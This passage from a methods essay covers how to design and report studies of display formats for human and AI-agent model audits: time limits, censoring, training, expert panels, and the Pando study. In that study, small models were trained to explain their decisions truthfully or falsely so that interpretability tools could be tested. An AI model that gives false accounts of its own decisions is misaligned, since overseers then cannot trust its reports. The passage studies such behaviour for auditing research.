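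Most teams will instead run long sessions with very few people. Paying ten auditors per format for 24 hours each would cost $48,000. If the true success rates were 80% in one format and 20% in the other, a study of that size would still miss the difference more than a third of the time.

### Several answers from one long session

A cheaper approach is to run only the long session and stop auditors at set times, for example after 10, 20, 40 and 60 minutes, to write down the flaw they most suspect and how confident they are, from 0 to 100%. They get no feedback on these guesses. Researchers then plot the share of auditors who were right at each time and check whether the curves for the two formats cross. The confidence ratings also show who would probably have stopped early, and whether a format makes people sure of wrong answers.

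Asking for several guesses during one long session costs no more in pay than the session alone. But four guesses from each of 100 people contain less information than one guess from each of 400 people, because someone who is stuck at 20 minutes is often still stuck at 40. Asking for guesses can also change the audit. Someone who writes "plate" at ten minutes may stick with that answer, or may notice how little evidence they have for it. A second group that gives only a final answer would show whether the interruptions had changed the result.

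A guess made ten minutes into an hour-long session tends to underrate what people could do with a slow format if they knew they had only ten minutes, because people who expect an hour can spend the start of it learning the tool. The guess is still useful for estimating how well a team would do if it had to leave an audit unexpectedly.

To study how deadlines affect auditors who know about them, researchers need a separate group for each deadline. Testing the same people under two deadlines would save money, but participants whom Swaroop and colleagues had put under time pressure kept working fast after the time limit was removed. An auditor who has found the fork also can't search for it again under another deadline.

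Researchers can also use a single long session to record when each auditor first names the flaw. If an auditor stops before naming it, researchers know only that it would have taken longer. Statisticians call such a time censored, and the Kaplan–Meier method can use it without requiring researchers to count the auditor as having succeeded or failed.

Suppose 20 people start an audit and four find the flaw in the first 20 minutes. Eight others then leave. Of the eight who remain, four find it before the hour is up. The chance of not finding the flaw is 16/20 in the first 20 minutes and 4/8 in the rest of the hour, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 overall, so an estimated 60% would find it within an hour. Counting the people who left as failures would give 40%, and excluding them would give 67%.

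The 60% figure is right only if the people who left would have done as well as those who stayed. In an audit, people often leave because they are getting nowhere. If none of the eight who left would ever have found the flaw, the true figure is 40%. Censoring at a fixed end time doesn't cause this problem, because the session stops for everyone regardless of progress.

Researchers also need a rule against rapid guessing, such as allowing three guesses in total or charging for wrong ones. Otherwise, someone who names thirty objects in the first minute, including the fork, will seem to have discovered it. Researchers should also compare the whole curves rather than rely on the hazard ratio, the common summary of such data. The hazard ratio is a single number for how much faster people succeed with one format than with the other. It is a valid summary only if this advantage is constant throughout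 the session, which is not the case if one format works better early on and the other works better later.

### Training and small expert panels

Training everyone before the clock starts separates the time needed to learn a display from the time needed to use it. Researchers could give auditors a practice model with a different flaw and let them start the timed session once they can do a few basic operations. This makes the timed session shorter and its results less noisy.

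Coury and Boulette trained people over two sessions with 384 examples. Average answering time fell from 6.1 to 3.6 seconds with numbers and from 3.5 to 1.8 seconds with the polygon, so a test in the first session would have measured people who were still learning. Only those who reached 90% accuracy could take the timed test. If a display is hard to learn, a rule like this removes more people from the group using it and leaves the quickest learners. The score after training also leaves out the time and effort people spent learning.

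A small panel of experts can provide more data if each person audits several models. For example, twelve experts could each audit eight models with different flaws, using the summary for four and the tool for the other four. The researchers would vary the order and make sure each model appears equally often with each format. These 96 audits would cost about $230,000 with 24-hour sessions, or about $19,000 with two-hour sessions.

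Testing each person under both conditions removes some of the variation between people from the comparison. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI advice in pathology, 28 participants made 560 judgements, half of them under time pressure. Their reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, and the paired comparison gave a t-statistic of 2.8. With 28 different people in each condition, the same averages and spreads would have given a t-statistic of about 1.8, too low to be significant in the usual two-sided test.

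*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) analyses repeated cases with mixed-effects models, which estimate the effect of the display while allowing for difficult cases, differences in expertise and repeated exposure. Such a model can't make up for having only twelve experts. One who is exceptionally good with the tool would affect eight of the 96 audits. If the 96 audits were independent, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points. Pairing may improve on this, but the results would still come from only eight flaws. The experts will also learn what kinds of flaws the organisers plant, so their eighth audit may be easier than their first. The habit of hurrying can also carry over from one audit to the next, so it is safer to give each person more than one format but only one time limit.

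### Agents with the same evidence

Researchers can cheaply test AI agents in every condition, since they can repeat the agents' audits, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and vary the token budget while keeping everything else the same. But an agent's tokens don't correspond to a person's minutes, and an agent may handle a thousand lines of numbers more easily than a blurry picture. If the ranking of formats reversed among agents as the budget grew, that would be a good reason to run the same comparison on people, but it wouldn't show the time limit at which the ranking reverses for people.

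When agents choose their own questions, differences between tools are also hard to explain. One agent may do better because its tool revealed something inside the model, or only because it happened to ask better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by giving every agent the same evidence. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model's hidden rule used one to four of these. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to explain them falsely, and some gave no explanation.

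The agent saw ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions. It might also get one kind of extra information about the same ten cases. From this it wrote down a rule, which another AI model applied to 90 new cases. The table gives the share of the audited model's decisions that the rule predicted correctly:

| Information | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
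| Ten cases only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a decision, while circuit tracing maps the internal steps that led to it. Relevance patching helped with all three kinds of model. Asking the model to explain itself worked best when the explanation was true and made results slightly worse when it was false.

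Zhong and colleagues also show mathematically why it helps to fix the evidence. Let D be the cases and decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The most that the tool can add to the best possible accuracy is

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide, measured with natural logarithms. If I is 0.02, the tool can't add more than 10 percentage points. If it is zero, the tool adds nothing. When D and V are the same for every agent, a gain has to come from W. When agents choose their own cases, D changes too, and the gain mixes the tool's information with the quality of the questions.

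When the test was repeated with 3, 5, 20 and 50 cases, the ranking of methods stayed the same, but the gaps narrowed as the number of cases increased. With three cases, relevance patching added about 10 points for models that gave a false explanation or none, compared with 4 or 5 points with ten cases. The number of cases determines the amount of evidence, but it isn't a time budget, because the agent didn't have to decide how long to spend on each case.

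Fixing the evidence also prevents much of the exploration that an exploratory format is meant to allow. A tool might lead an auditor to suspect that forks matter and edit one out of a picture, but an auditor limited to ten fixed pictures can't do that. *The Effect of Task Demands and Graphical Format on Information Processing Strategies* recorded how people gathered information before making a choice, and its results suggest that the display format influenced their strategy. A design that makes everyone read the same evidence would miss this effect.

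Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that fixed cases don't reflect the full complexity of real audits, and they suggest letting agents choose cases as a next step. When the rules are most complicated, random cases often don't include the ones that would reveal the rule. For models that had learned no explanation, every method they tested scored between 57% and 61%. Researchers could run one version with fixed cases and another where auditors choose their own, with the same tools in both, and compare the format effects. If a tool helps only when auditors can choose their own cases, its benefit probably comes from leading them to better questions.

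### What to report

Even a study with one time limit and one rate of pay is more useful if readers can tell what the session was like. Kaur and colleagues offer a template for documenting incentives. For audits with display formats, a report should include at least the following:

- Time allowed and time used, separately for each format. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who saw highlighted features took 1.9 times as long over their second decision as people without an explanation. With a bar chart they took 3.2 times as long, and with text 4.0 times.
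- The pay rule in full, including base pay, the bonus for a correct answer, any penalty, and when researchers could refuse to pay.
- The hourly pay that people actually received with each format. Haduong and Smith guaranteed $20 an hour, but the average after bonuses was $33.
- Training, including how long it lasted, whether it counted towards the time limit, and what auditors had to achieve before they could continue.
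- Exclusions by format, with the reason for each and the scores before and after. When *Fool Me Once?* (2024) analysed how quickly people judged medical cases, it left out the 5.1% of cases that took over two minutes, as probable interruptions. Average times rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 43.1 with the most complex kind, so a cut-off like this could remove more careful reading from one format than from another.
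- The stopping rule, including whether auditors could leave early, whether they knew the deadline, how many guesses they had, and how the researchers counted people who stopped without an answer.
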